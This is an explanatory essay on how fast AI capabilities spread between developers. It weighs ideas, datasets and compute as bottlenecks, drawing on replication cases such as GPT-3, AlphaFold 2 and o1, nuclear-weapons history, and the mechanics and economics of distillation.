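# Fast and slow diffusion of AI capabilities: ideas, datasets and compute

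## The claim and the terms it needs

Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build, hold or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system of a given capability from the first developer to others. Its speed affects who can use powerful AI, which laws can restrain that use, and how much time society has to prepare for a new capability. According to a common argument, the speed depends on which ingredient is scarce. If developers lack an idea or a dataset, the capability will spread fast once somebody has found it, because copying either costs next to nothing. The capability will spread slowly if they lack computing power, because nobody can copy a chip.

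### How developers make a large model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight". During training, the network makes predictions about examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each mistake. The result is a file containing a very long list of weights, together with a fairly short program for applying them.

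Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images or other material, from which it learns general patterns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then fits the model to its uses. Developers show it worked examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). This stage needs less computing power but a lot of labour. Inference comes after training and means running the finished model to produce outputs. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more computing power for inference than their predecessors did. Acquiring everything needed to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

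The best-known account of the inputs is Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* summarises the subject in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad is data, algorithms and computing power. Buchanan's example is GPT-3, a text generator from the American developer OpenAI. The engineers assembled almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes, devised an algorithm with about 175 billion adjustable weights, and ran it on high-performance computers for days.

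Compute is computing power for AI, counted in operations (FLOP) for a training run and in chips for a developer's whole stock. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Developers also use compute for inference and for testing ideas before they commit to a big run. The compute used for these tests, called experiment compute, can be a large share of what a laboratory owns. Compute-rich developers have enough compute to work at the frontier, and compute-poor developers have roughly a tenth of that or less.

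"Algorithms" in the triad is a loose term for algorithmic insight, the knowledge of how to build or train a model better, such as a new network design or a post-training recipe. Data includes both the raw text used in pretraining and the smaller, more expensive collections that experts write for post-training. Many writers add talent as a fourth input, which is closely related to algorithmic insight because people take ideas with them when they change jobs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the movement of staff and interns among the important ways ideas spread (Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*).

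The inputs also act on one another. A better recipe lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and the capability obtained per unit of compute is called compute efficiency. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, expresses this as a product:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

A developer who finds a training recipe four times as efficient can train the same model with a quarter of the compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would previously have needed four times as much. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the results the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is the increase in the number of actors who can reach a fixed capability. The performance effect is the increase in the capability that each actor, including the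 leader, can reach with the compute it has.

### Diffusion, adoption and renting

"Diffusion" has a second meaning that is at least as common. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes a race for the frontier and a second race, "diffusion", meaning getting AI into use. Economists mostly use the word in that sense too. "Adoption" is a better term for it, because AI can be widely used without its capabilities spreading, and vice versa. If every clinic in a country relied on a chatbot that one foreign company ran on its own machines, adoption would be very high but no capability would have left the company. If a security service stole a model and never used it, the capability would have spread without any adoption.

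The clinics in this example rent access to the company's model. They send questions to the company's computers and receive answers, and the company can read the traffic, refuse some requests or close the account. Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, named the deliberate version of this arrangement "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as a developer offering capabilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Because the company keeps this control, renting does not count as capability diffusion. It can lead to diffusion, however, because a customer may collect the answers and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation.

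Describing the speed of diffusion requires two more terms. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability and the first to reach it from a stated group of followers, such as Chinese developers or university laboratories. Both depend on whether unreleased models count. If the leading developer holds a model back for six months, a lag measured from its release is six months too short.

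### The ladder of access

A model can be partly open, though discussions of who "has" a capability often assume that it is either open or closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: closed to outsiders, staged release, hosted applications, programming interfaces, downloadable models and fully open models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) also calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. For diffusion, four levels are enough, and the important difference between them is whether anyone can take the capability back.

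| Rung | What the actor has | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Using | Answers from a model on the developer's machines, through an app or a programming interface | The developer, at any time |
| Holding | A copy of the weights, to run on hardware of the actor's choice | Nobody, in practice |
| Modifying | The means to train a model further, adding skills or stripping out safeguards | Nobody, if the actor holds the weights; the developer, if the work happens on its own service |
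| Training one's own | Recipe, data, chips and staff for making a new model | Nobody outright, though suppliers can refuse further chips |

The break comes between the first rung and the second. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or Meta's Llama 4. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined actors can still find copies elsewhere. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

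Most developers who publish a model's weights don't publish its training data or training code. Someone who downloads such a model may therefore be able to run and modify it but not to make its successor. Someone who has the weights may not even be able to run the model. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary laptop.

### The argument in premises

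With these terms the argument goes as follows.

1. To build a system of a given capability, a developer needs ideas, data and compute.
2. Ideas and datasets are cheap to copy, and once they are out nobody can recall them.
3. Compute is costly, slow to build and impossible to copy.
4. The input that a follower finds hardest to get sets the speed at which the capability reaches that follower.

A capability spreads fast when the scarce input is ideas or data and slowly when it is compute, and the two cases call for different policies.

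Bostrom made much of this argument when he asked whether AI developers should publish their work. He observed that software and knowledge about algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. If everybody had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them could use AI close to the state of the art. He was unsure whether openness would strengthen or weaken existing powers, because that depended on whether hardware or software turned out to be the bottleneck. Epoch AI argues that if many actors can easily replicate the innovations that make training cheaper, another laboratory will catch up shortly after each breakthrough, and novices could eventually afford to train models good enough to help them make biological weapons.

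Premise 2 applies only to ideas that are no longer secret. Bostrom thought one company or a small group was more likely to make a critical algorithmic discovery than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's compute. So when ideas are scarce, the argument implies that a capability does not spread while the secret holds, possibly for years, and then reaches a great many actors nearly at once.

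Premise 4 carries most of the weight, and a formula brings out what it assumes. Suppose a follower goes after all three inputs at the same time. Then, leaving aside the training run itself,

lag = max(time to get the ideas, time to get the data, time to get the compute)

Suppose a follower could learn the recipe in 2 months, assemble the data in 5 and finish a computing cluster in 24. The lag is 24 months. Getting the recipe from a spy on the first day would not shorten it, but getting the chips from a supplier a year early would cut it to 12 months. A second follower, a cloud company with idle chips, might reach the same capability in 5 months. Which input is scarce therefore depends on both the capability and the follower.

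Taking the maximum is right only if the inputs cannot substitute for one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states the general rule that whether one input can hold back output depends on how complementary the inputs are. Flour and an oven are complements, since no amount of flour makes up for a missing oven. Ideas and compute are at least partly substitutes, as the equation for effective compute implies. A developer with little compute who finds a recipe ten times as efficient raises its effective compute by the same factor as if it had bought ten times the chips. The argument holds only if such substitution is limited over the period in question.

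### Two imagined worlds

Two extreme cases show how much the spread of an AI capability depends on which input is scarce. In the first, only one company has the secret of a powerful model, but the secret fits on one page, and anyone who has read it can train and run the model on a laptop. In the second, the recipe is in every textbook, but training the model takes a billion-dollar cluster of chips, which only one company has.

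A leak has different effects in the two worlds. In the first world, an employee can photograph the page and post it, and by evening anyone who wants the capability has it. The company can dismiss the employee and sue, but it can't make the page secret again. In the second world, a leaked recipe is worth nothing because everyone already knows it, so a thief would steal the weights instead. The thief, and everyone the thief shared them with, would then be on the second and third rungs of the ladder if they had the hardware to run the model, but they couldn't train the next one.

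A ban on chip sales, by contrast, achieves nothing in the laptop world unless it extends to ordinary computers, billions of which are already in people's homes. In the cluster world, it stops a rival from reaching the top rung until the rival finds another supplier or learns to make the chips. Clusters that the rival finished before the ban keep working.

If a researcher publishes the page in the laptop world, the result is the same as if it had leaked, except that someone chose to release it, and that choice is made only once. In the cluster world the original recipe is already public, so the interesting case is an improved recipe that halves the compute required. A cluster costing half a billion dollars is now enough to train the old model, and some new actors can afford one. This is the access effect. The company with the billion-dollar cluster reads the same paper and trains a better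 model, which is the performance effect. Publication has spread the old model's capability but may not have reduced the company's lead.

The time available for defence also differs. This adaptation buffer is the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In the laptop world, it lasts until the secret gets out, and nobody can know in advance when that will be. In the cluster world, it lasts at least as long as it takes to pay for and build a second cluster, and outsiders can watch the construction.

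### Big Compute and Proliferation

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, draws a similar contrast about the real world. It opens with a remark by Emilio Segrè, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, that all the committees and plans would have come to nothing if a few nuclear quantities had differed by a factor of two. Policy for a dangerous technology depends on technical facts that nobody chose, and Kembery worried that those facts were changing for AI while policy was not.

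In what Kembery calls the Big Compute paradigm, capable models come from a few conspicuous companies with vast data centres. This helps regulators in three ways. First, they have few companies to watch. Second, the size of a training run indicates in advance what a model may be able to do, so a law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Third, chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so a government can count and withhold them.

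The Proliferation paradigm is Kembery's name for what happens as those conditions weaken. Five developments push towards it: small models that need little compute; hidden models that regulators never learn of; augmented models, which gain new abilities through users' clever prompting or cheap further training; decentralised computing across scattered machines; and open-weight release. Regulators then see less, must deal with far more actors and jurisdictions, and face steps that nobody can reverse. Kembery therefore wanted governance to extend beyond large clusters to cover access to algorithms and weights, scattered sources of compute, and the information that unlocks dangerous abilities in existing models.

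These paradigms are less cleanly separated than the laptop and the cluster. Kembery expected Proliferation to supplement Big Compute, with both kinds of model existing at once. Open-weight release belongs partly to each, because a company may need an enormous cluster to produce a set of weights, but once it publishes them, they can be copied as easily as the page in the first world.

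## Why ideas can be copied and chips cannot

According to Premise 2, ideas cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can take them back once they are out. Economists treat these as separate properties, because a company can own something that is easy to copy and still keep it to itself for decades. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) set out the distinction as part of a theory of economic growth.

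### Rival and excludable goods

Bostrom observed that software and knowledge about algorithms are non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't prevent anyone else's. A lorry is rival, because only one person can drive it at a time. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry depends only on the nature of the good, but excludability also depends on the law. The owner of a computer program can exclude people by encrypting it or by suing those who copy it. Romer called technology in general a non-rival, partially excludable good.

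Skills are harder to copy than ideas. Romer compared the design for a hard disk drive with the ability to add. Anyone can photocopy the design for a tiny fraction of what it cost to create. The ability to add is tied to a particular person, who can be in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first.

Romer put the consequence in a formula. Let A stand for the non-rival inputs to production, X for the rival ones and F for the output. Then

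F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with a $10 million factory and 100 workers. To double its output (λ = 2), it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't need to design the drive again. A rival who gets hold of the design can also skip that work, but needs its own factory and workers. In AI, A includes the training recipe, and X includes chips, electricity and engineers' working hours. A follower who gets the recipe for free doesn't have to pay to discover it, but still has to pay for all of X.

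| Item | Rival? | How an owner can exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insight | No | Secrecy, occasionally a patent |
| Training code | No | Secrecy, copyright, access controls |
| Weights | No, though every running copy occupies chips | Computer security, and serving the model only from the owner's machines |
| An engineer's skill | Yes | An employment contract, until the engineer leaves |
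| Chips | Yes | Physical possession |

A chip's blueprint is an idea and can be copied like any other design. Someone who stole the drawings for the best AI chip could fit them on a disk, but would still need one of the world's few factories capable of making the chip.

### How insights get out

Premise 2 is true of ideas as far as rivalry goes. How long a developer can exclude others is uncertain, and often the developer doesn't even try. Companies publish papers about their methods and release some of the software they use for training. Ben Cottier called the effect a "diffusion cascade" in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities. Keeping a model private only partly protects its developer, because other groups publish datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of method until somebody can build an equivalent.

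Insights also spread through people. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions researchers' gossip and job changes, such as moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. Hiring is the only route that transfers skill along with information. Staff also move to the leaders, especially from universities to the richest companies, so the leaders both gain and lose from these moves.

Ideas can also be stolen, as atomic bomb secrets famously were (discussed below). Cottier left leaks and espionage out of the study because they did not seem to have mattered for the models it covered. This is weak evidence that they didn't matter, since competent theft is hard for a researcher to detect.

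Competitors can also learn a good deal about how a product works once it is on sale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which one company makes an advance and sells it, then the others work out what the company did, reproduce it and close the gap. Some of them also train their own models on the product's outputs.

Finally, followers can learn merely that something is possible. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. Once one laboratory has a breakthrough, others realise that they can achieve it too and put their effort there. In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, he and Graham Spinardi describe an example from the history of nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, many people in France thought that only a superpower could build an atomic bomb. Britain's successful test in October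 1952 undermined that belief, and in 1954 the French government committed to a weapons programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no sign that the French tried to copy an existing design.

### GPT-3 and its followers

Cottier's study is the most detailed account of how one AI capability spread. It covers nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", meaning roughly that they resembled GPT-3 in design and purpose and were at least about as capable. The other two were weaker but interesting for other reasons. For each model, Cottier estimated when its developer produced it, how much the computing cost, how many people worked on it, and what helped or hindered them. Companies seldom publish such figures, so most of these are best guesses.

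OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Seven months later DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had a better model called Gopher. Nobody outside OpenAI could get the weights of an equally good model until May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 was published. Meta had built that model, OPT-175B, as a replica of GPT-3 and gave it to researchers who applied. Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of people could qualify.

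DeepMind's lag was probably nearer eleven months than seven, because Cottier estimates that OpenAI published its paper about four months later than it could have. DeepMind then held back its own paper on Gopher for about nine months. Someone who relied only on publication dates would have dated both models too late.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
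| Compute cost including trials and experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges are Cottier's 90 per cent confidence intervals. The replica's final run cost a seventh as much as the original's, but most of the difference may come from Meta's newer generation of chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, rather than from copying. OpenAI's total spending on compute was about four times the cost of its final run. Meta's was still about three and a half times the cost of its own, even with OpenAI's paper to work from. Both ratios rest on rough estimates, so they show only that a published recipe did not obviously make experiments unnecessary.

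Compute was the main obstacle for the followers. Cottier estimated that in an average project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as the raw training text. Skill was the next obstacle, and salaries understate its importance because a developer may be unable to find the right people at any ordinary wage. Cottier judged that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of weights. Algorithmic insights were not a serious obstacle, because most had become public.

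Skill and compute could partly replace each other. In 2022, only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a total compute budget of about $2 million, because only they wasted so little compute. With about $10 million, a team of four with two years' combined experience could have done it, even with slower training and some failed runs. These figures are uncertain by a factor of three or more in either direction, but many companies could afford the extra compute needed to make up for having less skill.

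DeepMind and Google's other AI teams, by contrast, already had the chips, the engineers and the data. According to Cottier, they had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models would improve as they were made larger. They learned both from what OpenAI published. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up followers in general, ahead of donated compute and free software. In the formula for the lag, the scarce input was an idea for DeepMind and compute for nearly everyone else, and their lags differed accordingly.

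### AlphaFold 2 and o1

OpenAI described GPT-3 at length, so the case can't show what happens when a developer keeps its method secret. Two later cases are closer to that situation.

AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. When DeepMind first presented its results, it disclosed only that the network turned data on related proteins into a finished structure in one process and used certain known types of component. It kept the exact architecture and training methods secret. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team nevertheless built a system called RoseTTAFold within seven months and published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. On a standard measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90.

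So the outline was enough to reproduce most of AlphaFold 2's performance. It is hard to tell whether the missing ten points were due to the secret details, since the academics probably also used only about half as much compute. They were able to attempt it because the compute needed was modest, 64 chips for four weeks. Training AlphaFold 2 itself took around a hundredth of the operations used to train GPT-3.

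The other case is o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released as a preview in September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but it did not publish the details. Several other laboratories had reasoning models within months, some of them trained with several times less compute. Cloutier and colleagues compared the models on tests typical of the period, using a scale on which the period's best model scored 100. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was 12 points behind o1. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after o1 was announced.

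These months are only a rough measure of how long copying took. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by the middle of 2024, every major laboratory was already publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. OpenAI's rivals may therefore have been close to the same discovery. But OpenAI must have finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real lag was longer than the public one.

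The three cases show no sign that followers needed longer when the leader disclosed less, but so few cases can't establish much, especially since far more money and attention were going into AI in 2024 than in 2020. The record is also biased, because people write up the reproductions that work. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, also tried to replicate GPT-3 and had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

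### The tacit-knowledge objection

Historians and political scientists who study weapons have good reasons to doubt that ideas travel so easily. Governments have repeatedly obtained complete weapon designs and still needed years to build the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi explain this by distinguishing explicit knowledge, which people can write down and send, from tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words. The standard example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a manual and which even good riders can't explain.

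The explicit part of designing an atomic bomb turned out to be fairly easy. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in which a government laboratory gave the task to three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and could use only unclassified sources. Building a bomb was harder. When J. Robert Oppenheimer was planning the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, he thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The technical staff grew to around 3,000 in less than three years, mostly because of practical difficulties the physicists had not foreseen, such as casting high explosives without cracks or bubbles.

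Those who came later had to go through much of this again. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. The Soviet team decided to copy the design and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that the stolen information had not much reduced the number of experiments. Britain had an even better start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and could compile a manual from memory, but it needed five years. The British explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and took several years to master it.

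The problem may be worse for complex modern weapons. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that imitation saves time and money only if the imitator can easily acquire the necessary industrial base and the leader's know-how spreads. Both conditions held around 1900, and Germany soon built battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but neither holds for a stealth fighter. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre in some engine parts can affect the whole system. China has still struggled to match the American F-22, even though, according to Gilli and Gilli, it has used cyber espionage more extensively than any other country.

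If training a frontier model is like building a stealth fighter, premise 2 is wrong in practice, however easy it is to copy a file. But the nuclear dates overstate the case, because the Soviet Union had to create an entire industry to produce plutonium, which is a rival good like a chip. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper summary of their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this was a massive effort in a country devastated by war. Scarcity of material therefore explains some unknown part of the four years. They also concede that later programmes benefited from knowing how hard the task was, and that simpler routes to a crude bomb may exist.

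AI also differs from aircraft in ways that help the imitator. A follower in AI can buy the most intricate part, the chip, with the manufacturer's tacit knowledge already built in. The Gillis' argument probably fits chip-making much better than model training, which is another reason a stolen blueprint is of so little use. An AI developer can try a method on a small model and see within days whether it has any effect, while a bomb designer could carry out only a limited number of very expensive tests. Experienced AI engineers can change employers, whereas states did what they could to stop weapons scientists from moving between programmes. Some know-how also stops being tacit when engineers turn it into software. Cottier lists free tools for large-scale training among the accelerating factors, and these tools spared later teams work that the GPT-3 team had to do itself.

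Tacit knowledge still matters. Skill was the second-largest obstacle in Cottier's cases, and Epoch AI reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would probably not do if they could get the answers from their American competitors. But the delays in the AI cases run from a few months to about two years, and in the longest of them compute was a bigger obstacle than skill.

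Leading developers may also share less with others. In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70 per cent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed about their language models than they had been in the preceding three years. OpenAI's handling of o1 fits that forecast. How well secrecy protects an insight depends on what kind of insight it is.

### Insights that fit in a sentence

Some of the most valuable insights in recent AI fit in one sentence. DeepMind and Google lacked one of them in 2020: "Larger models trained on more text get better in a predictable way." Another is "For the same compute, use a smaller model and more text." DeepMind published it in March 2022, and Rethink Priorities estimates that it cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. "Let the model write out its reasoning, and reward it when the final answer is right" gives a competent rival a good idea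 of where to start on a model like o1. A rival that reads any of these sentences still has a lot to do, but it knows which research direction is worth funding.

Other insights are too long for a sentence but fit in a file, such as the exact architecture, the settings of a training run, and the code that divides the work among thousands of chips. The RoseTTAFold team had to work without these details. A developer can keep them secret as long as its security holds and its staff are discreet, but a leak reveals them in full.

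The remaining work needs a practised team that can notice when a training run is going wrong and guess why, keep thousands of chips busy even though some fail every day, and judge which results from small experiments will hold at a hundred times the size. Developers of reasoning models also have to build large collections of tasks on which a model can practise by trial and error. Epoch AI doubts that they can avoid this by training on a rival's outputs. A follower acquires these abilities by hiring people who have them or by learning from its own mistakes.

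Short insights are the hardest to keep secret, because a developer usually reveals them by selling the product. OpenAI could hide how it had trained o1, but it could not sell a reasoning model without revealing that reasoning models worked. A developer could instead show nothing at all. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research behind it in 2020, somebody else would have discovered one or the other after about six months, with a 90 per cent interval from one month to eighteen. Several rich laboratories were already close to that idea, but one that nobody else was close to might stay secret for much longer, and outsiders could not count such cases.

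## How datasets and distillation pass capability from one model to another

According to Premise 2, datasets, like ideas, cost almost nothing to copy. But a dataset is too large to convey in a sentence, and its owner can keep it on a guarded server for years. Much of its value can still spread, because anyone allowed to query a model trained on it (the teacher) can distil some of what that model learned into another model (the student). Distillation takes several forms, which require different kinds of access to the teacher, so not everyone can use all of them.

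### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google, where the most accurate systems were too slow and expensive to run for large numbers of users, so they wanted to train a big model and then transfer its knowledge to a small one.

Distillation uses the probabilities a network gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. These probabilities contain information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a network shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still a far higher one than it gives "carrot".

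A language model does the same with words. Suppose the teacher has to continue the sentence "The vet examined the …" and there are only three words to choose from. It computes a score z for each word and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely words count for more in training.

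| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5 | 0.879 | 0.705 |
| cat | 3 | 0.119 | 0.260 |
| carrot | −1 | 0.002 | 0.035 |

Training then reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(p, q) + w × H(y, q₁)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the raised temperature, q₁ is the student's at temperature 1, and y is the correct answer. H(p, q) = −Σ p_i ln q_i is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when q equals p. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small w. The factor T² is needed because the gradient from matching the teacher's probabilities shrinks as 1/T².

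Suppose two students at T = 2 both give "dog" a probability of 0.70, but one gives "cat" 0.26 and "carrot" 0.04, while the other gives "cat" 0.04 and "carrot" 0.26. If the correct answer is "dog", the second error is the same for both students. The first error, H(p, q), is 0.71 for the student that favours "cat" and 1.13 for the one that favours "carrot", so the mistake is visible only in the error that uses the teacher's probabilities.

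On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned from the probabilities that the large network gave to each possible digit. Hinton and colleagues also tried removing every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, after they adjusted one setting to suit the test. It could only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

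This form of distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model generally don't provide enough of them, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026). The model's owner has them, and so does anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

Developers now use a variant in which the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). *MOPD* (2026) used this method to combine several specialised teachers into one student, and closed 91 to 95 per cent of the gap between student and teachers. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have adopted the method, and according to *UI-MOPD* (2026), DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), each teacher must return the probabilities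 of its 32 most likely tokens at every position, and must divide text into the same tokens as the student. *MOPD* also found that training was stable only when the teachers and student had the same origin. The method is therefore good for merging a company's own models, but of little use for distilling a rival's closed model.

### Imitating written answers

Distillation, as most people now use the term, needs only text. The developer collects questions, has the teacher write out its reasoning and answers, discards the bad ones, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. The text records which token the teacher wrote but not the probabilities behind it, though many samples together preserve much of that information. If the teacher in the example completed its sentence a thousand times at a temperature of 1, it would write "cat" about 119 times and "carrot" about twice, and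 a student trained on all thousand sentences would learn roughly the right proportions.

Anyone with an account can buy a model's answers, but its reasoning is harder to get. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 (discussed below), considers the answers very hard to train on without the reasoning. OpenAI hides its reasoning models' full reasoning by default, and Google soon stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects.

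The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1, described in the developer's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek assembled 804,745 examples, about three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest tasks such as writing and translation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek then trained several smaller open-weight models on these examples, including four from the Qwen family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It used no reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

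| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school pupils, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

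The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's main general-purpose model and had no training in long reasoning. On GPQA, the same student wasn't far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. DeepSeek reports ordinary training on written examples, although Epoch AI describes these students as having learned from R1's probabilities. An outsider who could read R1's reasoning could have trained a student on written examples in the same way.

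DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's solutions. That model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, against 72.6 per cent for the distilled one. Distillation also took less compute, so it was the better method for a developer with a small model and few computing resources.

### What the savings consist of

The largest published saving in compute comes from Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, a study by the computer maker Lenovo. They estimate training compute as 6 × weights × tokens, and the compute for running a model as 2 × weights × tokens. Qwen3 8B has 8 billion weights and its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. For a distilled model of the same size, Wani and colleagues add the compute R1 needed to write the examples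 to the compute the student needed to learn from them, and get 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations. They conclude that distillation is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient.

That comparison leaves out the student's own pretraining. The distilled model started from Qwen3 8B's pretrained weights, which had already taken nearly all of the 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations to produce. Distillation added only about 0.05%. The study also has two smaller problems, which roughly cancel. It assumes 750 tokens per example, although DeepSeek reported 5,355 for its original set, and it counts all of the teacher's weights, although only a small part are active at a time.

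The extra compute raised the AIME score from 76 to 86 but barely changed the GPQA score (61 against 62). The gain was probably modest because the ordinary model had already had similar training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller Qwen 3 models learned from Qwen's largest one. Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model without such training, rose from 10 to 50 on AIME and from 30 to 49 on GPQA.

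Still, the small number is the one that matters to someone who can download the pretrained model for free. At the efficiency the Lenovo study assumes, one pass over DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens would take a single H100, a common AI chip, about 150 hours, or $300 at $2 an hour. That is enough to reach the third rung of the ladder, modifying a model, but it brings the person no closer to training one from scratch.

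Olmo 3 is a better guide to what distillation saves a developer that does its own pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built it and published its weights, data and code. The institute trained the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 32B. Post-training began with 2.25 million examples, and R1 and QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, generated much of the reasoning in them. The final version scored higher than Qwen 3 on the 2025 AIME (78 to 71) but lower on GPQA (about 57 to 67) and on a programming test (83 to 90).

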